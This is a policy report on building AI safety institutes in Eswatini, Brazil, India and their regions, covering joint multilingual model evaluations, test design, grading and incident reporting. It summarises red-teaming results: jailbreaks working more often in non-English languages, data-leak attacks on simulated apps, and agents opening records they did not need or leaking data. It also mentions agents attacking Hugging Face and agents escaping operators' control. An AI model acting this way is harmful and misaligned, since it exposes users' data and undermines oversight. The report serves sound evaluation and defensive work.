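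The centre plans to draw on two international standards, one on how organisations manage AI and the other on AI risk management. These are useful for auditors, but they don't replace tests of a model's behaviour. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell a chatbot that gave dangerous advice in siSwati. The partners are also building an AI platform, which could create a conflict of interest when they assess AI systems, so someone else should test that platform.

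The partners plan to host a regional summit on AI safety and standards in Mbabane in July 2027. Publishing a test of one widely used system in siSwati by then would give other governments an example to copy.

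## National institutes in Brazil and India

Brazil and India could anchor a regional institute more easily than Eswatini, because both have large economies, many universities and existing AI programmes. However, Brazil's national institute is still a proposal from two research organisations. India's government announced its national institute in January 2025 and is paying for safety projects, but in October 2026 an official still referred to the institute's formal creation as a future step.

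### The Brazilian plan

ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, wrote the Brazilian plan in 2025 with support from CEBRI, a foreign policy think tank. The plan proposes an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, or AISO, which is unrelated to the similarly named AI Safety and Opportunities Collaborative. Microsoft paid for part of the work.

ITS Rio addresses opportunity as well as safety because it thinks the first institutes focused so heavily on safety that governments could neglect other questions, such as competitiveness. In its view, governments can study risk with benchmarks, stress tests and readiness reviews, but they promote innovation mainly by funding it or cutting red tape. It also worries that a vague remit would let national security crowd out debates that matter more for development.

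The plan presents this as part of a worldwide shift, citing the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and the renaming of Britain's institute. Governments in Paris did talk a good deal about investment, but the renaming is a poor example because the institute's new name stresses security rather than opportunity.

ITS Rio gives few examples of what work on opportunities would involve. The institute could measure benefits and harms in the same test. If clinics in Bahia wanted a triage tool, for example, it could measure how often the tool missed emergencies described in Portuguese and how much of the nurses' time it saved. The health ministry would need both figures. But if the institute also had to promote AI adoption, its staff might hesitate to publish a bad result.

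Not everyone ITS Rio consulted wanted such a broad remit. ITS Rio discussed the draft with more than 40 members of an international network of research centres in Paris, then with more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government organisations. One suggestion was that the institute keep to safety and risk, particularly "red lines" such as UNESCO's opposition to AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. Several participants wanted Brazil to produce technology rather than only consume it, which fits the opportunity side of the remit better.

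AISO would do research, write technical guidance and bring together people who work on AI in different sectors and countries. It would also connect Brazilian laboratories with institutes abroad, acting as a "hub of hubs". It would have no regulatory powers. Because new test methods are expensive to develop, it would mostly adapt existing ones, but someone would still have to check that a method designed for English works in Portuguese.

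### Legal form, money and rivals

ITS Rio wants neither the government nor companies to control the institute alone. It considers two legal forms. An independent centre could have a board drawn from several sectors, like the committee that steers Brazil's internet governance, but officials would find it harder to take part formally. A government body could consult outsiders, but it would struggle to raise money from anyone except the state. ITS Rio leans towards the independent centre because no single group could easily take it over, but accepts that such boards decide slowly and tend to be cautious.

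The plan has no budget. People consulted suggested public, private or mixed funding. An institute with mixed funding could use Brazil's legal category for science and technology institutions, or an existing institution of that kind. Private money would need strict conditions, especially if developers that funded the institute also sat on its board.

ITS Rio returns most often to the problem of overlap with other bodies. Inmetro, the national metrology institute, already does research on AI reliability and has opened an AI centre. The data protection authority handles AI that uses personal data, and the national AI plan includes a future centre for algorithmic transparency. A bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 would add an authority with powers to audit AI systems and punish violations. The same few specialists could be working for all of them, and ITS Rio already considers experts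 scarce and expensive.

Putting AISO inside Inmetro might be the simplest option. Inmetro's network samples products already on sale and sends them to accredited laboratories. Testers could do much the same with a chatbot by buying ordinary access, without asking the developer's permission. However, Inmetro also writes mandatory technical rules, so companies might doubt that an AI team there was purely advisory.

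There is no public sign that the federal government has adopted the plan, although officials know about it. They were the majority in the consultation, and CEBRI also advertised a closed workshop on the idea in Brasília. Schwab and colleagues recorded no evaluation body in Brazil in July 2026. According to MatrixGo's *Sistema Nacional de IA*, the government has sent Congress a bill for a National AI System, which would organise the development, regulation and governance of AI across the state. That system could give AISO a place to report to, but it would not create AISO.

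### India's hub and its partners

India debated whether it needed an institute. In 2024 Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected companies to support one, partly because the ability to test AI could help avoid burdensome regulation. A contributor to a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found industry more sceptical, with companies fearing that the institute would become "another bureaucratic address". The contributor also asked why India should copy any foreign model.

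By December 2024 the Indian government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international organisations about the institute's scope and operating model, as it told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. In January 2025 it announced that the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, would "incubate" the institute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central body assigns work to universities, research centres and companies.

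In May 2025 IndiaAI invited applications from prospective partners, each of which would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The hub would assign the cells work that suited their expertise and adjust the assignments as needs changed. The institute's mandate is to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write guidance for Indian conditions, run training and prepare the country for the next generation of AI. For example, the hub might ask a speech laboratory to build a detector for cloned voices in Tamil and a law faculty to draft guidance for the police who would use it.

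This arrangement lets India use specialists where they already work instead of hiring them away from universities. But cells that each study one topic could miss a dangerous capability that depends on several skills, such as finding a software flaw and then writing code to exploit it. The hub would need enough engineers of its own to combine the cells' work. Companies can also become partners, so the hub should not let a company's cell assess that company's products.

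### Projects and results to late 2026

The IndiaAI Mission began funding safety projects before it announced the institute. The first projects included work on removing data from a trained model, reducing bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms. A second call, in December 2024, drew more than 400 proposals, and a committee chose five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. The five include work on deepfake detection, bias audits and security tests for generative AI.

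Thirteen projects were in place by October 2026, and the mission planned to add more after the institute's "formal constitution", the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). In the same report, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". That may be too harsh, since researchers have tested models' safeguards in 12 Indian languages. But a study becomes a useful benchmark only when developers and buyers run it regularly, and the projects have not yet produced an Indian test that developers and buyers use this way.

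A lack of money is probably part of the reason. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, lists ₹20.46 crore over five years for the mission's safety programme, out of a total budget of ₹10,371.92 crore. At 90 rupees to the dollar, the safety programme gets about $2.3 million, or less than $500,000 a year. Its share of the mission's budget is 0.2 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for computing. The American institute had $10 million for one year. $500,000 a year would not support thirteen research projects and a serious testing laboratory, even though Indian salaries are lower and partners contribute their own buildings and staff.

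Official descriptions conflict on whether the institute has been set up. The 2025 call for partners states that it "has been established". In July 2026, a minister told parliament that it "is being established" as a research hub, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). In October, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that the country still needed one. Most likely, the institute works as a programme within the mission but does not yet have a settled legal form or permanent staff. Schwab and colleagues can reasonably count it as an evaluation body, but a neighbouring country looking for a partner might find no organisation to sign an agreement with.

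India's institute also differs in purpose from those that test frontier models before release. Britain's institute had tested five models by June 2024, seven months after it opened. The Indian mandate covers benchmarks and "preparedness", but does not mention testing before release. Yet Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when he explained why AI needs guardrails. Of the known Indian projects, the one on generative AI security is the closest to addressing those dangers. Most of the others concern deepfakes, bias and privacy, which affect far more Indians today.

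The government may still give the institute a larger role. On 8 October the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). If the eventual rules require companies to have risky systems tested, the institute would be an obvious body to set the tests.

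### How the two designs compare

| | Brazil's AISO | India's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advice on AI's risks and benefits | Indian tools, guidance, training and preparedness |
| Independence | Strong on paper, with a board from several sectors | Limited, since a government mission funds and directs it |
| Technical capacity | None yet; could borrow Inmetro's laboratories | Thirteen projects and a network of partners |
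| Access to unreleased models | Not covered in the plan | Not part of the published mandate |
| Status in December 2026 | Proposed | Announced and funding projects; formal creation reported as pending in October |

India is well ahead of Brazil on capacity, but Brazil has a better, though untested, approach to independence. India also has a conflict of interest to resolve, because the mission that incubates its safety institute also pays Indian start-ups to build language models. A poor test result for one of these models could reflect badly on the officials who chose the start-up.

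The same funding could solve part of the access problem. India could require start-ups that receive its grants to submit their models for testing before release, which would give the institute practice. Foreign developers have no such obligation, but India has more than 900 million internet users, and a company that wanted to sell to its government would have good reason to cooperate. Brazil's market is smaller but still large enough to give developers a reason to respond to its requests. Until either country has agreements with developers for early access, its testers will have to rely on open-weight models and products already on sale.

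### From a national body to a regional one

For a national institute to become regional, other governments need something they can rely on and some influence over the work. Inviting foreign visitors is not enough. Sharing tests would be the easiest start. If an Indian cell wrote and checked a set of harmful requests in Bengali, testers in Bangladesh could use it with few changes, and testers in Sri Lanka could do the same with a Tamil set. The hub would need only to publish the tests, or share them privately if developers might train their models to pass them.

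Portuguese-language tests developed in Brazil would be useful in Angola and Mozambique, but Brazil's neighbours would need tests in Spanish. AISO could instead offer those neighbours a way to check their testing set-ups against one another. Inmetro already joins similar comparisons, in which measurement laboratories across the Americas measure the same object and see whether their results agree. AI testers could each run the same test on one open-weight model, and a large difference between their scores would show that at least one set-up was faulty.

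Training requires more money but creates partners who can check the host's results. India has trained officials from other developing countries since 1964 under a foreign ministry programme, so it could add a course on AI testing without building a new organisation. It has already offered related help. Aryan's *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* reports that Vaishnaw planned to share computing capacity with some Global South countries. At the UN in July 2026, an Indian minister said that these countries must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). A few months' placement in an Indian cell would address that gap more directly than computing time, because the visitor would go home able to run a test.

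Hosting a secretariat should come last. It costs little, and a state can do it without controlling the group. Britain, for example, has become coordinator of the international network of institutes, according to the UK government. But a host influences the agenda, and smaller neighbours would want a say in choosing the director and the yearly programme. Hosting would be particularly hard for India in South Asia, where the main regional organisation, SAARC, held no leaders' summit for more than a decade after 2014, largely because of tension between India and Pakistan. A group of willing neighbours, or one based on shared languages, would be more realistic.

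The Brazilian plan proposes a national institute with international links, not a regional one. A regional institute could build on an agreement reached in Santiago in October 2023, when ministers and senior officials agreed to work towards an intergovernmental council on AI for Latin America and the Caribbean. The council would coordinate policy, so it would still need laboratories to supply it with evidence. It is unclear whether any Latin American government has formally proposed a joint safety institute. A practical first project could be to test Latam-GPT, an open language model that Chile's national AI centre is building with institutions from across the region. Several countries have an interest in knowing whether the model is safe, and they could test it without an American company's permission.

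## Testing AI models and reporting incidents across borders

Any joint test, whether of Latam-GPT or a large American model, goes through the same steps. Testers choose a risk, get access to a model, write test items, run them, grade the answers, report the results and try to get someone to act on them. Suppose a regional body in East Africa wants to know whether a popular model will help people write mobile-money scams in Swahili. It could do much of this work without permission, but some steps need the developer's consent, especially if the model is closed.

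Governments have some experience testing AI models across borders. The international network of institutes has published three joint exercises, and Singapore and South Korea have run a smaller one together. Singapore has also twice brought in experts from across Asia to attack AI systems in their own languages.

### Choosing a risk and getting access

A regional body can choose which risk to test for, but it has to define that risk narrowly enough for graders to recognise it in a model's answer. If the risk is fraud, for example, graders could look for messages in which a stranger poses as a relative who needs money. The body should also decide before testing how many bad answers would be too many. A ministry might tolerate an occasional bad answer from a homework helper but none from a bank's assistant.

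Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each of the network's joint exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Other members had some influence over the content. In the July 2025 exercise, for example, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. A country with little equipment can therefore still put its own concerns into a joint test.

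What testers can do next depends mainly on the kind of model:

| What testers want to do | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions as an ordinary user | Yes | Yes, where the developer sells access and its terms allow the test |
| Repeat the test on the same version | Yes, from a saved copy | Only while the developer keeps that version available |
| Hide the test items from the developer | Yes, on the testers' own machines | No, because the items pass through the developer's servers |
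| Study the model's internal workings | Yes | Only by agreement |
| Test before release | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |

Open-weight models are easier to test in almost every way, but a body that tested only those would miss many of the products people use. Ordinary paid access to a closed model would be enough for the Swahili scam test. Testing a closed model before release or with its safeguards removed would still require the developer's consent.

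Developers offer free credits to outside researchers, but the terms are poor for regular testing. Adan and colleagues looked at the programmes behind 12 African evaluation projects and found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. Researchers had to apply again for each project or when their credits ran out. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. A regional body would do better to negotiate a single multi-year agreement that includes a written right to publish.

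Adan and colleagues also found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the resources for running them never reached more than "partial" independence. They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. Dependence on the developer is still a reasonable worry in practice, because a team that relies on a developer's credits has a reason to avoid annoying the developer.

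### Writing the test items

Writing test items needs no one's consent, but it takes more than translation. In the network's February 2025 exercise, participants translated English test sets into nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these prompts kept English names or references to Japanese media figures. It also describes a prompt meant to get the model to breach copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team grading the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so complying would not have been a breach there.

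Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, are even harder to test in several languages. The July 2025 exercise required translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that a name sometimes changed in the task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

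It would be safer for Swahili speakers to write the scam test items from scratch, using local names and payment services. They should include some harmless requests, such as a leaflet warning customers about scams, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. They should also hold back some items for later, in case the developer trains its model on the items it has already seen.

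### Running the tests

A regional body can run an open-weight model on its own or rented machines, but some participants in the joint exercises left running the models to others. Singapore ran the February 2025 tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated them independently in Japanese and Mandarin. Of the network's ten members, only Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Canada's inclusion suggests that money is not the only reason, and Adan and colleagues caution that one can't tell from the records whether either country chose this role.

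A country that only translates and grades in a joint test cannot repeat the test when a new model appears. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the exercise.

Singapore and South Korea have tried a more equal arrangement. Their institutes agreed on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks, then each built its own test environment and ran the tasks separately (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely. The agents often finished a task but opened records they did not need or sent information to the wrong person.

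This design would suit states that distrust one another. If laboratories in India and China ran the same scenarios on separate equipment and got similar results, neither country would have to trust the other's report. The design costs more because each side has to build a working test environment.

| Exercise | Languages | Systems tested | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network pilot, November 2024 | 14 in a test of general knowledge | Llama 3.1 405B | Three existing tests | English well ahead of Yoruba and Swahili |
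| Network, February 2025 | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts per language | On average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's |
| Network, July 2025 | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | One closed and one open-weight model, as agents | 156 tasks per language | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23% |
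| Singapore and South Korea, 2026 | Not a language comparison | Three agents | 12 tasks | No agent fully correct and safe throughout |

In the February 2025 exercise, safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

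The July 2025 figures include harmless tasks that an agent failed by refusing them or being unable to work the tools, so they do not mean that the agents caused harm in more than half of the tasks. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. Baek and colleagues handled this better by scoring correctness and safety separately. If an agent never sent the email that might have leaked a health record, they marked that safety question "not applicable" and counted how often this happened.

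### Grading the answers

Once testers have the answers, they don't need consent to grade them either. The cheapest grader is another AI model, but it makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. In the February 2025 exercise, the AI grader's results differed from those of human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. It often marked an answer as safe when the model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

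Disagreement was higher for agents, at 15 to 41 per cent depending on the language and the grading model. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and no Indian institution took part in the exercise to check the Telugu and Hindi. The AI graders also tended to be more lenient than people, so a body that relied on them would usually overstate how safe models are.

Human graders also disagree. In the July 2025 exercise, they differed over whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Baek and colleagues reduced such disagreement by asking narrow yes-or-no questions. "Did any email contain a password?" is much easier to answer consistently than "Did the agent protect sensitive information?"

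### How many items a test needs

Many published tests are too small to support comparisons between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English and 35 unsafe answers to a combined 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The combined gap is probably real, but the results for single languages are less certain. In Tagalog, the model gave five unsafe answers to 75 prompts. If it were equally safe in Tagalog and English, a difference at least that large would still occur about 6 per cent of the time, according to a standard exact test.

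A worked example shows what a stronger test would take. Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 5 per cent of harmful requests in English, and the regional body wants to detect a rate of 10 per cent in another language. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that does not exist, and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of items needed in each language:

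*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435

The 0.075 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen error levels. At 435 items per language, testing 25 languages takes about 10,900 items, plus another 435 for the English baseline. If two people each grade every answer in the 25 languages, at three minutes per answer, the grading takes about 1,090 hours in total.

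This assumes one model, one answer per item, equal numbers of items in each language, graders who make no mistakes, and items that are independent of one another. Ten versions of the same scam would count for much less than ten different scams. On the other hand, using matched items in both languages can reduce the number needed, because differences between items matter less. Two of the assumptions have a particularly large effect:

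| Design | Items per language | Items in 25 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 435 | About 10,900 |
| Stricter threshold, to allow for making 25 comparisons | About 860 | About 21,400 |
| AI grader that misses 30% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones | About 1,320 | About 33,000 |

The stricter threshold matters because 25 comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce about one false alarm on average, even if the model were equally safe in every language. The AI grader in the last row would disagree with perfect human graders on 6 to 8 per cent of answers, a lower rate than the February 2025 grader's in Japanese or Telugu. Its mistakes would still triple the number of test items needed, because they would shrink the measured gap between the languages from 5 points to about 3.

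By this standard, the 699 prompts in the February 2025 exercise were enough to compare overall rates in fully translated languages, but not to compare most types of harm separately. Its 100 prompts on violent crime could reliably detect a rise from 5 per cent only if the new rate reached about 17 or 18 per cent. Seah and colleagues say that 156 tasks per language were too few for statistically significant findings. At pass rates near one half, a test of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more.

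### Singapore's regional red-teaming exercises

Fixed test items find only the problems their writers thought of. Red-teaming lets people try whatever they like, so it is better at finding new failures but worse at measuring how common they are. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a red-teaming exercise with institutes from nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Experts in language, culture and society looked for stereotypes in four models, working in English and eight regional languages.

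IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that the 54 experts who attended in person flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained graders confirmed 1,335 of them. Of the confirmed cases, 69.4 per cent came from regional languages and 86.1 per cent needed only one prompt. Another 308 people took part online and flagged 3,104 answers, of which graders confirmed 1,887.

These numbers can't be used to rank the models or languages, because participants asked each model different questions and many were more fluent in their own language than in English. Some questions also forced the model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked one because it was named first. Graders rejected about 40 per cent of the flagged answers in each round, which shows how much people's ideas of harmful bias can differ.

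The next exercise, in January 2026, tested whether simulated AI apps would leak protected data. More than 80 experts took part from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste. They tested seven apps in English, then again in one of 12 regional languages. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), attacks succeeded more often in the regional languages in three of four categories. In the category with the largest gap, 53 per cent of attempts succeeded in regional languages, compared with 22 per cent in English. Another category differed by only one percentage point. Attacks that relied on social and cultural cues succeeded more often in English, at 38 per cent compared with 26 per cent.

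IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who took over an hour to get the data from an app in English, but got it immediately in Khmer. The overall rates provide little evidence about real products, because the organisers deliberately built weaknesses into some of the apps. Each country also used only one of two underlying models, so differences between countries could come from the model rather than the language.

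The 2026 exercise is still the closest thing Southeast Asia has to a working regional test. Observers included members of ASEAN's AI working group, and ASEAN AI Safe could reuse its method and list of partners. China, India and Indonesia, all BRICS members, took part in both exercises. They seem able to work together on bias and data leaks in commercial systems, although neither subject involves their military or most advanced research.

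### Reporting and acting on the results

A useful report of the Swahili scam test would give the exact model version, the date, the number of items, how people graded the answers and the margin of error. It would leave out the prompts that worked best, because criminals could copy them. The body could send those prompts to the developer privately and agree on a date for publication, as security researchers do with software flaws.

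The report should also name the model. Vij and colleagues name the two models in their exercise but do not say which results belong to which, and Seah and colleagues do not identify theirs. Omitting this information is reasonable when the aim is to improve test methods, but it does not help a ministry choose a supplier. A regional body's founding rules, and any agreement it makes with a developer, would need to give it the right to name models.

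Only the developer can fix a closed model, and it can do so for all users at once. With an open-weight model, anyone with the skills can improve the safeguards, but nobody can recall the flawed copies already in use. In either case, the regional body can warn buyers. Member governments can then refuse to buy the product, or require a fix if their law allows it. After the developer announces a fix, the testers should run the test items they withheld from the developer, which may have fixed only the examples it saw.

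### How incident reporting would work

Tests will always miss some problems, so governments also need to learn from failures in use. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes major harm, though each reporting scheme sets its own threshold. In his BRICS speech, Ramaphosa called for mandatory reporting but did not say how it would work.

Suppose a bank in Nairobi uses an AI agent that sends customers' savings to the wrong accounts. The bank knows about the losses, but the developer is better placed to find out whether banks in Kampala and Dar es Salaam have the same fault. The bank should have to report to its national regulator, and the developer to the regulator in every country where it sells the agent. Customers should be able to report too, in case the bank chooses not to. The regional body could then match reports about the same product from different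 countries.

A California law in force since January 2026 addresses some of the practical questions. Developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law exempts the reports from ordinary public-records requests. But it covers only a narrow set of severe events at large developers, so it probably wouldn't cover the Nairobi bank's losses.

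A regional scheme could require reports of deaths, serious injuries, large financial losses, disruption of essential services, and agents that escape their operators' control. Reports of near misses are just as useful, but companies can easily hide these events, so a voluntary and confidential channel would probably collect more reports than a mandatory one. American aviation has had such a channel since 1976. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reported within ten days. A regional AI body without regulatory powers could fill NASA's role if national regulators promised similar leniency.

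Neither of these schemes has to deal with governments that distrust one another. The closest working example is the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). A government must answer four questions about an event:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
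- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, which makes it harder to hide an event by not reporting it.

A weakness of the health rules is that countries can suffer for reporting promptly. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. A government that reports an AI incident could similarly see foreign customers drop its companies' products. An AI scheme could partly offset this harm by offering reporting states benefits such as technical help and early access to other members' warnings.

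The incident-reporting scheme could separate the warning from the evidence. All members would get a short alert with the product, version, type of failure and any known fix. The reporting state could keep the logs and customer records, or let a few agreed experts inspect them. If an AI agent misdirected payments, the alert alone would be enough for other banks to stop using the agent. Secret or military systems would almost certainly stay outside the scheme at first.

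The scheme wouldn't need a new office in every country. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* notes that Africa already has computer incident response teams, and ASEAN has a regional one. These teams know how to receive sensitive reports at short notice, but they would need training to recognise failures that don't involve a break-in, such as a clinic's chatbot giving the wrong dose.

### Computing power and staff

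Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the UN Development Programme that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. The figure is two years old and covers AI work in general, most of which needs far more computing power than a simple test. In more recent evidence, all 12 African projects relied on temporary resources, and none had all three of dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but they found no public record of it having its own computing power. Other researchers don't record that the institute exists.

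The worked example would need little computing power. If each answer ran to 1,500 tokens, 25 languages and the English baseline would produce about 17 million tokens. A single data-centre chip running a mid-sized open model at 1,000 tokens a second would finish in about five hours. The African projects also suggest that useful work can be done with modest computing resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, and South African researchers tested language models on university computers and paid cloud services.

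Testing agents and the largest models takes more computing power, because agents may take dozens of steps per task and the largest open-weight models need a server with eight or more high-end chips. A regional body could rent such servers for a few days at a time more cheaply than each member could buy them, although American export controls on chips may limit what some members can get.

The main difficulty is finding reliable people, who are harder to find than chips, and getting them back for the next model. The proposed tests in African languages face the same problem. Two graders in each of 25 languages make 50 people, and each would work for only about 22 hours. At an assumed $15 an hour, their pay would come to about $16,000. Writing the items would take longer, about 1,800 hours for 10,900 items at ten minutes each. IMDA called annotation the hardest part of its 2024 exercise, and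 graders at the in-person event found it challenging to finish in the time allowed.

Engineers are even scarcer. Singapore had 12 listed authors in each of the network's two 2025 exercises, while Kenya had four. Author lists are a crude measure, but four people could hardly write tasks, translate them, grade the answers and maintain a system for running models.

Even a regional body with a small team and a modest budget could test open-weight models and ordinary paid products in local languages, check other people's translations, and measure how well AI graders perform in each language. It could also find flaws in existing tests without running a model. Kenyan researchers did this in 2025 when they criticised an OpenAI medical benchmark for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice.

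A regional body would still need help from developers or richer institutes to test models before release, run large cyber tests on agents, or study the internal workings of closed models. It would get more from repeating a small test every three months than from one large study that it could not afford to update. Grading four rounds of the 25-language test each year would cost about $65,000, on the same assumptions.

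## What a shared code of AI ethics would contain

A regional body can measure how often a model gives unsafe answers, but its members still have to agree which answers are unsafe and what governments should do about them. A shared code would settle some of these questions. Emerging economies could draw on the BRICS leaders' statement on AI, the ASEAN guides, the African Union's AI strategy and the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. These texts, none of which is a treaty, have a lot in common on widening access to AI but much less on what governments themselves may do with it.

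### Who has endorsed what

BRICS leaders adopted their statement in July 2025, when Brazil held the chair. It contains guidelines that members can apply through their own laws, international frameworks or common technical standards. The leaders invited other developing countries to suggest changes, so they presumably hoped the guidelines would spread beyond BRICS.

ASEAN has two AI guides, both voluntary. The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) is mainly for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, such as systems that make predictions or recommendations. ASEAN endorsed it before Timor-Leste became its eleventh member. An expanded guide (ASEAN, 2025) is meant to help policymakers deal with generative AI.

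The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a plan for governments that covers 15 areas of action and runs from 2025 to 2030. The Union's Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, adopted it in Accra in July 2024. Governments were to work on rules and national strategies in 2025 and 2026, review the plan in 2027, and begin the main projects in 2028. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out. In mid-2024, only six of the 55 had a separate national AI strategy.

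The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact came from the AI summit India hosted in February 2026 and is separate from the declaration BRICS leaders adopted in the same city that September. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the AI Impact declaration as voluntary and non-binding, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

The number of endorsements has grown since the summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports endorsements from 88 countries and international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. The current list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural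 Development.

Nine of the ten BRICS members have endorsed the declaration, but only five of ASEAN's eleven members and 12 of the African Union's 55 have, so a compact built on it would start without most countries in Southeast Asia and Africa. The missing countries include South Africa, whose president later asked BRICS for an evaluation body; Malaysia, the planned host of Southeast Asia's AI safety network; Vietnam, which has a binding AI law; and Nigeria.

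The list includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, so any text they could all accept was unlikely to require much of them.

### Where the texts agree and differ

| Topic | BRICS statement | ASEAN guides | African Union strategy | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Each state's right to make its own rules and build its own technology | National law comes first | Protection from foreign influence and dependence | "Respecting national sovereignty" |
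| Human rights | "Fundamental rights", not defined | Fairness and privacy are among seven principles; human rights are not | Rights in the African Charter and the Universal Declaration | Not mentioned |
| Data | Fair access for developing countries; privacy under applicable law | Consent or another legal basis for using personal data | More open and shared data, within the Union's data protection rules | No rules on personal data |
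| Surveillance | Not mentioned | Facial recognition discussed as a matter of accuracy | Unlawful surveillance listed as a risk | Not mentioned |
| Open access | Encourages open-source models | Advises care where open-source products come with little information | Stresses open data and shared research | Open-source applications "where appropriate" |
| Safety testing | Independent audits for bias | Tests before and after release, with voluntary tools | Impact assessments, red-teaming and a centre of excellence | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
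| Military use | Excluded | Outside the main scope, though "dual-use" systems may be included | A risk that needs study | Not mentioned |
| Role of the UN | "At its core" | UNESCO's recommendation used as a reference | One of several forums where Africa wants more influence | Not mentioned |

All four texts support cheaper access to AI, better digital infrastructure and more training, and everyone who endorses the texts can expect to gain from these measures. BRICS, ASEAN and the African Union also want people to keep control over AI systems, and want training data that represents the populations the systems serve. A drafting group could probably agree on these points in a few days.

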